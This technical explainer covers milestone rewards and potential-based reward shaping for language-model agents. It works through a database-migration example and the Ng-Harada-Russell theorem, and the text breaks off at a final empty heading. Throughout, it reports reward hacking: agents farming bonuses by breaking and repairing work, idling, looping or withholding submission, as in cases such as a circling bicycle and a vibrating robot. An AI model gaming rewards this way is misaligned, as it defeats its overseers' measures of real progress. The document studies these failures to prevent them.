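# Potential functions and reward machines for agent tasks with milestones

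## Milestone rewards and the ways they can be paid

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the result, and making the actions that led to good scores more likely. Developers have applied it to large language models at scale since 2022, and many now use it to train agents, which are models that work through long tasks by running commands, editing files or querying a database. These tasks usually end in a pass or a fail, but have recognisable stages along the way. A milestone reward adds to the agent's score when it reaches one of those stages, which gives the training process something to learn from even when no attempt finishes the task. However, training pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest, and under some natural rules for giving milestone rewards, repeating a stage scores higher than finishing the task.

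### Agents, rollouts and returns

At each step, an agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (a number, often zero) and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, which generally gives a probability for each possible action. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. A step can be a single token, as in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), or a whole command. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses whole commands because an environment executes a command only once it is complete. Below, a step means one command together with its result.

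A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first prompt to submission or an exhausted budget. Its return is the sum of its rewards, in which later rewards may count for less:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later is multiplied by about 0.37, and at γ = 1 the delay doesn't change its weight. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1. The sum stays finite because every rollout ends. The sums below use γ = 1 unless otherwise noted.

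Most of this training gives only an outcome reward, a single number for passing or failing the whole task. This causes the fewest problems when the model writes one response and stops. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts that older setting with agentic training, where the model takes many actions in an environment it can only partly observe.

The workspace state is the condition of the files, databases and services that the agent acts on. The transcript is the text the agent has read and written so far, including tool calls and their results. If a script silently truncates a table, the workspace state changes but the transcript does not show it. The agent has to choose its next action from the transcript. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes this with an underlying state that is not observable and a policy that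 maps a history to a probability distribution over actions. A state check is a program that inspects the workspace directly and reports whether a milestone holds now, so the reward can depend on facts that the agent has never seen.

The theory of reward design mostly assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. The reward for a step then depends only on the state before it, the action, and the state after it, written R(s, a, s′). If the workspace counts as the state, a rule that rewards the agent when a file exists has this property. Giving that reward only on Tuesdays would break the property unless the state also included the day of the week. Rules that depend on the agent's earlier actions also lack the property if the state contains no record of those actions.

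### Comparing rollouts within a group

Group-relative training, of which GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is the standard example, runs the same task several times and scores each rollout against the others. In the form given by Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, a rollout with reward $R_i$ gets the weight

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon},$$

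where the mean and standard deviation run over the group and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions of rollouts with a positive weight more likely and those with a negative weight less likely. If four rollouts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the weights are about 1.7 for the success and −0.6 for each failure. If all four fail, every numerator is zero and the group teaches nothing; the same is true if all four pass. This is common on hard tasks. An agent that passes 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group of eight about 66% of the time, and at a pass rate of 1% the figure is 92%.

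Milestones can distinguish between attempts that receive the same outcome reward. In an example from Hu and colleagues, an agent has to rebuild a retail data warehouse from six months of messy files. They ran eight rollouts of a trained model, and none earned the outcome reward. Two submitted an incomplete warehouse, five ran out of context, and one built a complete warehouse but never submitted it. A program that compared the workspace with the known correct result after every turn could tell these attempts apart.

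But the formula's weights depend only on which rollouts collected more reward than their neighbours, so a rollout that earned its reward through pointless repetition is reinforced as much as one that earned it by making progress on the task. Agents readily fall into repetition even when it isn't rewarded. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which proposes milestones as a remedy, describes agents that frequently enter unproductive action loops and fail to identify the next useful stage.

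### A database migration, scored four ways

Suppose an agent has to move a shop's order records into a new database schema, the layout of tables and columns. Four state checks cover the work:

- backup taken: a backup file exists and opens;
- schema migrated: the tables have the new layout;
- data loaded: the old records sit in the new tables;
- totals verified: a saved report shows that the sums agree before and after.

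The example is invented but uses a real setting. *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026), which concerns agents that migrate Oracle databases to PostgreSQL, proposes that every migration task have its own executable checks and a list of tasks that must be completed first.

In one rollout, the agent takes the backup, migrates the schema, breaks the schema by dropping a table, puts the table back, and loads the data. The number of milestones that hold goes 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3. The agent then runs out of budget before verifying the totals, so the outcome reward is zero. How much reward should it get for the work it did?

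Let $c_t$ be the number of checks that are true after step $t$. The first rule gives a reward of $c_t$ after every step. The second gives 1 whenever a check turns from false to true. The third gives 1 only the first time each check is true in a rollout. The fourth gives the change in the count, $c_t - c_{t-1}$, which is negative when the count falls.

| Step | Action | Count after the step | Pay the current count | Pay when a check turns true | Pay first achievements | Pay the change in the count |
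|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Migrates the schema | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Drops a table | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Restores the table | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 5 | Loads the data | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Total | | | 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The totals matter less than what an agent could do to raise them.

**Rewarding the current count.** With three milestones in place, an agent that lists a directory over and over earns 3 each time. An agent that follows the same five steps, verifies the totals at step 6 and ends the rollout there with an outcome reward of 1 collects 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. Replacing the verification with two idle steps gives 9 + 3 + 3 = 15, and every further idle step adds 3. Without a step limit, the sum is unbounded. A discount bounds it, but it can still be large. At γ = 0.99, idling forever at a count of 3 is worth 3/(1 − γ)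 = 300. An agent that knew its step budget exactly would do better still by completing all four milestones, waiting, and submitting at the last moment, though a real agent may well miss that moment.

Hu and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model in two ways, rewarding it after every turn with either its current progress score or the change in that score. With the current score as the reward, rollouts grew longer and more of them ran out of context before submission. Both runs averaged 0.29 on the test tasks, but the best of five attempts averaged 0.35 with the current score and 0.40 with the change. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward rule, because the current-score run also stopped crediting earlier actions for later rewards.

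**Rewarding the agent whenever a check turns true.** Under this scheme, the agent has to keep acting to collect more reward, but it can do so by repeatedly dropping and restoring the table. Dropping it earns 0 and restoring it earns 1, so a thousand of these two-step loops earn 1,000. An agent that never breaks anything can earn at most 4 from the milestones, so any reward beyond that has to come from breaking something and fixing it. A discount again only caps the total. At γ = 0.99, the endless loop is worth γ/(1 − γ²), or about 50, which is still more than twelve times the most an agent can earn without breaking anything.

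*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports a small experiment with agents trained in a grid game where the player picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal within 640 steps. One version gave a fixed bonus every time an agent completed an event such as picking up the key. In all 20 training runs, the agents ended up farming the bonus, with about 297 pick-ups per episode. Each new pick-up requires a drop first, so 640 steps allow about 320 pick-ups, and these agents were doing little else. In a control version that rewarded each event only once per episode, the agents solved the task.

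Language models do a version of this in plain text. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models trained on dense rewards frequently repeat early steps of an argument that earn partial credit. To counter this, a grading model flags circular reasoning and deducts 0.3. The penalty helps only when the grader detects the loop, and it leaves the reward for the repeated steps in place.

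**Rewarding first achievements, or the change in the count.** Under either rule, the agent gains nothing from the loop or from idling. Under the third rule, the agent has already received the schema bonus, so restoring the table adds no reward. Under the fourth, the repair returns exactly the reward that the breakage removed. Wiewiora (2003) states the general property behind the fourth rule, that no cycle through a sequence of states yields a net benefit.

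Both rules give a total of 3 on this trace because everything the agent achieved was still in place at the end. Their totals differ when a rollout ends with progress lost. The rules also differ in whether they need a record of the bonuses the agent has already collected. Suppose the repair at step 4 is the same command as the migration at step 2 and starts from the same workspace. The state, action and next state are then identical in both steps, yet the first-achievement rule gives 1 at step 2 and 0 at step 4. That rule is therefore not Markov with respect to the workspace, and it needs a record, such as a list or a small automaton. Rewarding the change in the count does not. A one-time milestone bonus stops the loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can still change which of two routes an agent prefers.

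These calculations show which behavior earns the most reward, but a learning algorithm may settle on a different one. In another of Metoyer's experiments, agents were rewarded for relieving three "needs" that grew back over time, and no amount of key-grabbing could earn as much as solving the game. At the fastest growth rate, nine of ten agents kept grabbing the key anyway, and they earned less reward than the best known solutions on all 200 layouts Metoyer compared. Removing the incentive to loop gives good reason to expect less looping, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular training run will avoid it.

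### The bicycle and the ball

The problem is older than language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

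Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simple version of this case. A bicycle moves along a row of positions, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal at the right-hand end and −1 for each move. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for every move to the right. A move right and back now earns (3 − 1) − 1 = 1, and since the number of moves is unlimited, going back and forth eventually earns more than 100. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move to the left, the same two moves total −2, and the bicycle does best by going to the goal. This repair applies the fourth rule to distance, whereas the migration example applies it to a count.

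In the other well-known case, designers rewarded a football-playing robot for touching the ball, and it learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate (retold in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same behaviour as toggling between two states, touching and not touching. In the terms used above, a contact check turned true many times a second and gave a reward each time.

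*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), the paper that Klassen's lecture presents, traced such failures to designers who rewarded progress without penalizing its loss. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a reward equal to the change in some measure of the state does not change which policies are best, and they gave ways to build such measures from distances and subgoals. Newer designs still repeat the mistake. In one case that Wang and colleagues collected, a language model wrote the reward function for the key-and-door game and included 0.02 for every step forward. The trained agent walked in circles and solved the game about 5% of the time.

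A count of milestones also leaves out their order. If an agent migrates the schema before making the backup, its count still goes 0, 1, 2. All four rules give it the same reward as an agent that makes the backup first, although its backup is a copy of tables it has already altered. The state checks don't detect this either, because the backup file exists and opens. A designer who wants to reward milestones therefore has to work out how to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best for the original task, and how to assign rewards when the order of events matters and the workspace no longer shows it.

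## Potential functions and the telescoping sum

The fourth rule rewards the change in the milestone count, so the agent gained nothing by dropping and restoring a table. Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 construction generalizes that rule. It replaces the count with any function that assigns a number to each state, and it works for discounted returns as well as plain sums.

The function is the potential, written Φ. For a step from state s to state s′, the agent receives the potential difference

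$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of R, the reward that the task itself gives. Researchers call any reward added to guide learning a shaping reward, so F is one kind of shaping reward, and the agent trains on R + F.

For the database migration, let Φ be the share of the four checks that hold, so that each milestone is worth 0.25. At γ = 1, F is then the change in the count divided by four. But Φ doesn't have to be a share or a count. Klassen describes a potential that Ng, Harada and Russell used in a grid world where the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, at a cost of 1 per move:

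$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

Here n is the number of subgoals the agent has reached and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The formula roughly estimates the remaining cost, and each flag collected raises the formula's value by t/5. The state had to record which flags the agent had collected, because the agent's position alone doesn't show that.

### The sum along a rollout

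Let a rollout pass through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ has weight $\gamma^t$ in the return, so the potential differences contribute

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1})
={}& \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots \\
& + \big(\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big) \\
={}& \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).
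\end{aligned}
$$

Each bracket is the contribution of one step. The first term in a bracket returns with a minus sign in the next bracket, so the terms for every state from $s_1$ to $s_{T-1}$ cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. On the migration trace it gives:

| Step | Action | Φ before | Φ after | F at γ = 1 | F at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the backup | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.2475 |
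| 2 | Migrates the schema | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.2450 |
| 3 | Drops a table | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.2525 |
| 4 | Restores the table | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.2450 |
| 5 | Loads the data | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.2425 |
| Discounted total | | | | 0.75 | 0.713 |

At γ = 1 the total is Φ(s₅) − Φ(s₀) = 0.75. An agent that reached the same three milestones in three steps, without breaking anything, would also get 0.75. At γ = 0.99 the total is 0.99⁵ × 0.75, or about 0.713, and the three-step route gives slightly more (about 0.728) because it is shorter.

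The agent can influence γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on where and when the rollout ends, but not −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before it acts. In a task that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Forbes and colleagues note that much earlier work therefore considered only the starting term. For tasks that end, researchers usually set the terminal potential to zero. Either way, the potential differences in every rollout from s₀ add up to −Φ(s₀).

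### What the theorem guarantees

Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem has two directions. The first, sufficiency, is that R + F and R have the same optimal policies for any Φ. This property, called policy invariance, holds for any transition probabilities and task reward, so a designer can rely on it without knowing how the environment behaves.

The telescoping sum already suggests why, since every policy's return from s₀ changes by the same amount. The same argument works at each state the agent passes through. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

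$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

where the expectation is over the possible next states. Klassen's proof subtracts Φ(s) from both sides, then adds and subtracts γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

$$Q(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation for an agent that receives R + F, with Q − Φ in place of Q. The optimal values under the shaped reward are therefore

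$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The shift depends on the state but not on the action, so the actions in each state keep the same ranking. Suppose the migration agent has two milestones in place, so Φ = 0.5. Loading the data now would lead to a pass 60% of the time, and reworking the schema first would do so 40% of the time. With the outcome reward alone and γ = 1, the two actions are worth 0.6 and 0.4. Shaping subtracts 0.5 from both, giving 0.1 and −0.1, so loading the data is still better by 0.2.

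Klassen adds that the same shift applies to the values of any fixed policy, not just an optimal one. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best return still falls exactly 0.05 short after shaping, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. At γ = 1 the proof also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state, that the agent can earn nothing more there, and that the potential of that state is zero. A step budget satisfies the first condition.

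The theorem covers which policies are best, but a learner may still take a very long time to find one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad Φ can slow learning arbitrarily by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the environment. The natural candidate for an ideal Φ is the optimal value of each state, max Q(s, a). In a deterministic environment, every optimal action then earns exactly zero in total and every other action earns less than zero, so a single step reveals a mistake. Even this Φ doesn't guarantee fast learning.

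In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested this potential on a 25-by-25 grid with an agent that kept a table of estimated Q-values. The agent learned quickly when the estimates started at 0, but failed to converge within 100,000 training steps when they started at 1 or −1. The starting values matter because a fixed potential affects such a learner much as changing its starting estimates would, as Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*.

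### Other forms of shaping reward

The theorem also establishes necessity. If a shaping reward depends only on s, a and s′ but is not a potential difference, then adding it changes which policies are optimal in some environment with some task reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe such an environment as one that exploits the shaping reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the result up to rescaling the reward by a positive factor and adding a constant.

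The undiscounted case gives the intuition. A shaping reward is a potential difference exactly when its sum along a route depends only on where the route starts and ends. Otherwise, some two routes between the same two states have different sums, say 1 and 0. If the agent must choose between those routes and the task reward favours the one with sum 0 by half a point, the shaped agent takes the wrong route because shaping gives the other a full point more.

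Other shaping rewards can still be harmless in some environments. Suppose no optimal policy for the shop's migration ever drops a table. A designer could then deduct 0.5 for each drop without changing which policies are optimal, even though the deduction is not a potential difference, since dropping and restoring a table sums to −0.5 instead of 0. In another migration, where the best route starts by dropping an obsolete table, the same deduction could make a worse route optimal.

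Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes a given environment tolerates. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if there is a function Ψ of the state such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R₁. Ψ is the value function for the new reward. Optimal actions must achieve it and all other actions must fall short, but they can fall short by any amount. Potential differences are a special case of this.

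Checking the condition requires knowing which actions are optimal, which is usually what training is supposed to find out. The condition also guarantees only that the best policies stay best. If a fairly good policy sometimes drops a table, the deduction for doing so could push it below a poor one. Potential differences preserve the whole ordering of policies, which Skalse and colleagues suggest may be prudent because learning algorithms often stop short of the optimum.

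Skalse and colleagues also considered policies that give every action some probability, using an exponential formula that favours better actions. Far fewer changes to the reward leave these policies the same. The reward can change by a potential difference, be redistributed among the possible results of the same action as long as the average stays the same, or both.

Some researchers have tried to use shaping rewards that preserve the optimal policies without being potential differences. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple example, F = R, which doubles the task reward. The optimal policies stay the same, but the sum of this F depends on what the agent does, so F can't be a potential difference. This doesn't contradict the necessity result, because that result concerns an F chosen in advance that has to work for every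 task reward, and this F is copied from the task reward.

The method takes an arbitrary bonus and corrects it only where the learner's value estimates indicate that it would change which action is best. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, it outperformed earlier methods that preserve optimal policies. But the exact guarantee holds only if the value estimates are exact, and they are poor early in training.

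### Loops and idle steps

At γ = 1, the shaping rewards over a whole loop must sum to zero, since the loop starts and ends in the same state. Individual steps in the loop can still earn a positive reward. In the migration, for example, restoring the table earns 0.25. Bahrpeyma points out that some accounts of the theorem therefore go too far when they state that a loop generates no shaping reward.

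With γ below 1, a loop of k steps from s back to s sums to

$$\gamma^k\Phi(s) - \Phi(s) = -(1-\gamma^k)\,\Phi(s).$$

Dropping and restoring the table from Φ = 0.5 at γ = 0.99 therefore sums to −0.00995. If the designer had instead defined the potential as minus the share of milestones still missing, the same state would have Φ = −0.5, and the loop would earn +0.00995. This doesn't bring back the bicycle problem, because the loop also delays all later rewards. If the terminal potential is zero, the potential differences from this state to the end of the rollout sum to −Φ(s) = 0.5. After a two-step delay they are worth 0.9801 × 0.5 = 0.49005, and adding the 0.00995 from the loop gives 0.5 again.

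An idle step is a loop of length one, with F = −(1 − γ)Φ(s). At γ = 0.99 and Φ = 0.75, each idle step has a shaping reward of −0.0075. At γ = 1, the usual setting for language-model agents, the shaping reward is zero. An agent that lists the same directory 300 times between two milestones then gets the same shaping total as one that goes straight to the next milestone, so only a step budget or the task reward can give the agent a reason to hurry.

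A designer could subtract a small fixed penalty at every step. At γ = 1, that penalty can't be a potential difference, because a potential difference is zero on any step that leaves the state unchanged. The penalty changes the task to favor shorter rollouts, which may well be what the designer wants. For γ below 1, Müller and Kudenko note that a constant reward c on every step equals shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1), so a penalty of 0.01 at γ = 0.99 corresponds to Φ = 1 everywhere. The equivalence fails at the last step, where the terminal potential has to be zero. Subtracting 0.01 per step leaves out that final correction and can change the optimal policy.

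Discounting can also give a negative reward for real progress. Müller and Kudenko show that when Φ is positive, a gain of δ earns less than zero if

$$\delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s).$$

At γ = 0.99 and Φ = 0.75, the threshold is about 0.0076. A milestone worth 0.25 is far above it. But on a checklist with 200 equal items, each item is worth 0.005, and completing one at this point earns 0.99 × 0.755 − 0.75 = −0.00255. Idling would earn −0.0075, so completing the item is still better. With negative potentials, small losses of progress can earn a positive reward.

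### When the discounts differ

The cancellation works only if the γ in the shaping term is the same as the γ in the learner's return. Suppose the designer uses a different value, γ_F. Since γ_FΦ(s′) equals γΦ(s′) + (γ_F − γ)Φ(s′), the sum becomes

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) + (\gamma_F - \gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

The extra sum is a small version of the rule that rewarded the current count after every step. The agent gets a small reward for each step it spends at a high potential if γ_F is larger than γ, and a small penalty if γ_F is smaller.

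A designer can easily make γ_F too large, because rewarding the plain change Φ(s′) − Φ(s) sets it to 1. Suppose the learner uses γ = 0.99, there is no step limit, and the terminal potential is zero. The agent is at Φ = 0.75, and if it submits now it passes half the time.

| Reward scheme | Submit now | Idle forever |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shaping with γ_F = 0.99 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
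| Shaping with γ_F = 1 | −0.25 | 0 |

With matching discounts, submitting is better by 0.5, just as it is without shaping. With γ_F = 1, the agent does better by never submitting, because submitting loses 0.75 and idling loses nothing. Wang and colleagues don't claim policy invariance for the reward functions their language model wrote, partly because these functions don't enforce the discount correction.

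The opposite mistake is to copy γ_F = 0.99 from a textbook into a framework that trains with γ = 1. On the five-step migration trace, this lowers the total only from 0.75 to 0.7275. But an agent that reaches a potential of 0.75 and then spends 200 steps on the last milestone loses 1.5, which is more than the outcome reward of 1, while an agent that never completes a milestone loses nothing.

### Potentials that change during training

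A designer may want to revise Φ during training, for example to give more weight to a milestone that agents keep missing, or because Φ comes from a model that is itself still learning. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this preserves the optimal policies if the shaping term is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t),$$

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ is the time at which it arrived in s′. In other words, the potential of each state must be the one in force when the agent got there.

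The reason is again the cancellation. Each state in the middle of a rollout enters the sum twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves, and the two values have to match. Suppose γ = 1 and the agent arrives in a state with potential 0.5. The designer then revises Φ so that this state has potential 0.6, and the agent moves on to a state with potential 0.85. The correct reward for the move is 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35. Using the new function for both states gives 0.25, which makes the total 0.1 too low. An agent in a state that the revision didn't affect would lose nothing, so the total would depend on the route.

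Devlin and Kudenko found that an agent could learn the shortest route through a maze, 41 steps, even while the potential kept changing. Before this proof, the published opinion was that the potential had to converge before the agent could. Each time the agent entered a cell, they drew a new random potential for it, either between 0 and 50 or between 0 and the cell's distance from the goal. The second version tended to reward moving away from the goal. The agent learned the 41-step route in both cases, although it took longer than an agent without shaping.

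For algorithms that store old steps and train on them again, Bahrpeyma warns against recomputing the arrival term with a newer potential while keeping the departure term as recorded, because the two no longer cancel. Recomputing both terms with the current potential is valid for that fixed potential, but each revision of the potential then changes the reward function the learner has to fit. Devlin and Kudenko's result doesn't cover how well the learner adapts to these changes.

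The shift in the Q-values must also be the same for every action. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) shows that a published method broke this condition. The method learned a potential for each state-action pair from an adviser's rewards. Its inventors set the initial potential to zero and believed that the Q-values would shift only by that amount. The paper shows that the Q-values shift by the current potential, Φ_t(s, a), which can change the ranking of the actions.

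The method was tested on a two-by-two grid with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. Adding the current potential back before choosing an action allowed the agent to find that route. But when the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice.

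## Whether the last state keeps its potential

The sum of the potential differences along a rollout includes the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on the agent's final state and therefore on its actions. A designer can remove this term by setting the potential of the last state to zero, or keep it, which rewards the agent for the condition in which it leaves the workspace. Setting the potential to zero preserves the original task exactly. But it also gives every failed rollout the same total, however far the agent got, even though designers usually add milestone rewards to tell those rollouts apart.

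### An agent that chooses the wrong ending

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two end states. The task reward is 0 for entering the first and 100 for entering the second. Their potentials are 1,000 and 10, and the state before them has a potential of 0. With shaping, the first choice is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent wrongly prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

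Ng, Harada and Russell ruled out shaping rewards for actions taken in a goal state, but an agent takes no actions there. Grześ points out that the goal state's potential still enters the reward for the step that leads into it. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on that final step, but the sum of shaping rewards then stops one state sooner, at Φ(s_{T−1}), and unequal potentials there cause the same problem.

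The rule that works is to set Φ to zero for the state where a rollout stops. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in any other rollout that passes through it and continues. The potential then depends on time as well as state, which Devlin and Kudenko's result allows.

The last state's potential is usually set to zero, but other values can work. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, prove that the optimal policies stay the same as long as the expected boundary terms don't depend on the agent's action. At γ = 1, a potential of 5 in every end state would therefore leave the optimal policies unchanged, as 0 does. With a smaller γ it could change them, because 5γᵀ is larger for rollouts that end sooner.

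Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, state the result for a language-model agent with a limited number of steps. They train a small controller that decides when a frozen language model should retrieve information, call a tool, draft, check, revise or submit. With γ = 1, at most H steps, and a potential that is zero at step H, they show that

$$J_\Phi(\pi) = J_G(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi_0(s_0)],$$

where $J_G(\pi)$ is the expected task score of controller π and $J_\Phi(\pi)$ is its expected total with shaping. The subtracted term is the average potential at the start, which is the same for every controller. The proof is the telescoping sum with its last potential set to zero. Yi and Song set Φ to zero everywhere in their own experiments, so those experiments don't show whether shaping of this kind helps.

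### The last step takes the progress back

In the migration example, the agent loaded the data at step 5 and then ran out of budget. The state after step 5 is therefore the last one. At γ = 1, the two choices give:

| Step | Action | F with the terminal potential kept | F with the terminal potential at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the backup | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 2 | Migrates the schema | +0.25 | +0.25 |
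| 3 | Drops a table | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 4 | Restores the table | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 5 | Loads the data | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| Total | | 0.75 | 0 |

The agent had accumulated 0.50 before step 5, and this last step cancels all of it. Loading the data was progress, yet it receives the largest penalty in the rollout. An agent that listed directories until the budget ran out would also have a total of 0.

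If the potentials are negative, the last step gives a reward instead. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) covers agents that navigate a grid with lava. When Φ is at most zero and end states have a potential of zero, stepping into any end state earns −Φ(s), which is never negative, even if the end state is lava. In the migration, if Φ is minus the share of milestones still missing, an agent that takes the backup and then immediately submits gets +0.75 for submitting. Neither lava nor early submission becomes the best choice, because the shaping rewards add up to the same total over the whole rollout for every ending. But these jumps do affect a learning algorithm that works from single steps or short stretches of a rollout.

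### When the budget runs out

A rollout can end because the agent submits or because it uses up its tokens, turns or time. Grześ's rule requires zero potential in both cases. Suppose the designer sets the potential to zero on submission but forgets to when the budget runs out, perhaps because different parts of the code handle the two events. The agent has three of the four milestones in place and would pass half the time if it submitted now. Submitting gives an expected total of 0.5, since the shaping cancels. Letting the budget run out gives 0.75, because the agent keeps the potential from its three milestones. The mistake therefore discourages the agent from submitting unless its chance of passing is above 75%.

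Discounting can make this mistake almost harmless. For the lava grids, where the time limit appears to be 324 steps, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* bounds the leftover term's effect on the difference between two policies' returns at 2γ³²⁴ times the largest absolute value of Φ. The bound is about 8% of that value at γ = 0.99 and 200% at γ = 1.

Language-model agents exhaust their budgets often. Hu and colleagues found that an untrained 27-billion-parameter model filled its context of 65,536 tokens before submitting in 52% of its rollouts on their tasks. Developers who train on outcome rewards have handled these rollouts in several ways:

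- *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, counts them in the group's statistics but doesn't update the model on their text.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that left them out of the update altogether. Many good rollouts in that run were long, so this discarded most of the batch and the reward stopped improving. The remedy was to raise the length limit.
- *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a coding agent, gives 0.5 to a rollout that solves the task but hits a limit, and 0 to every unsuccessful rollout.

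Hu and colleagues keep the potential of the last state whether or not the agent submitted. Under their rule, the agent earns 0.25 for a complete but unsubmitted warehouse and less for a partly built one. The agent has no reason to hold back a submission, because submitting keeps the potential and adds the chance of passing.

### Failed rollouts that all look the same

Consider four rollouts of the migration, still with γ = 1 and the potential at full weight:

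| Rollout | Φ at the end | Outcome reward | Total with terminal potential at zero | Total with terminal potential kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists directories until the budget ends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the backup and submits | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Completes everything except the totals | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Completes all four milestones and passes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the terminal potential at zero, the totals are just the outcome rewards. If a group consists only of failures like the first three, group-relative training that compares totals learns nothing from it, just as it would without milestones. No choice of Φ can fix this, because shaping is guaranteed to shift every return by the same amount, so rollouts that were tied before shaping are still tied afterwards.

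The problem also affects agents that aren't language models. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) consider a task that rewards only reaching a goal. If the terminal potential is zero, all rollouts that miss the goal have the same return, so the agent can't use returns to judge how close it came. Cipollone and colleagues keep the potential and accept that the shaped task may have different optimal policies.

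Shaping with the last state's potential set to zero is more useful to a learner that updates its estimates after every step, as Q-learning does. A good potential can improve those estimates long before the learner has seen a complete successful rollout. An algorithm that only compares the total rewards of finished rollouts has no such estimates to improve.

### Partial credit in TEV

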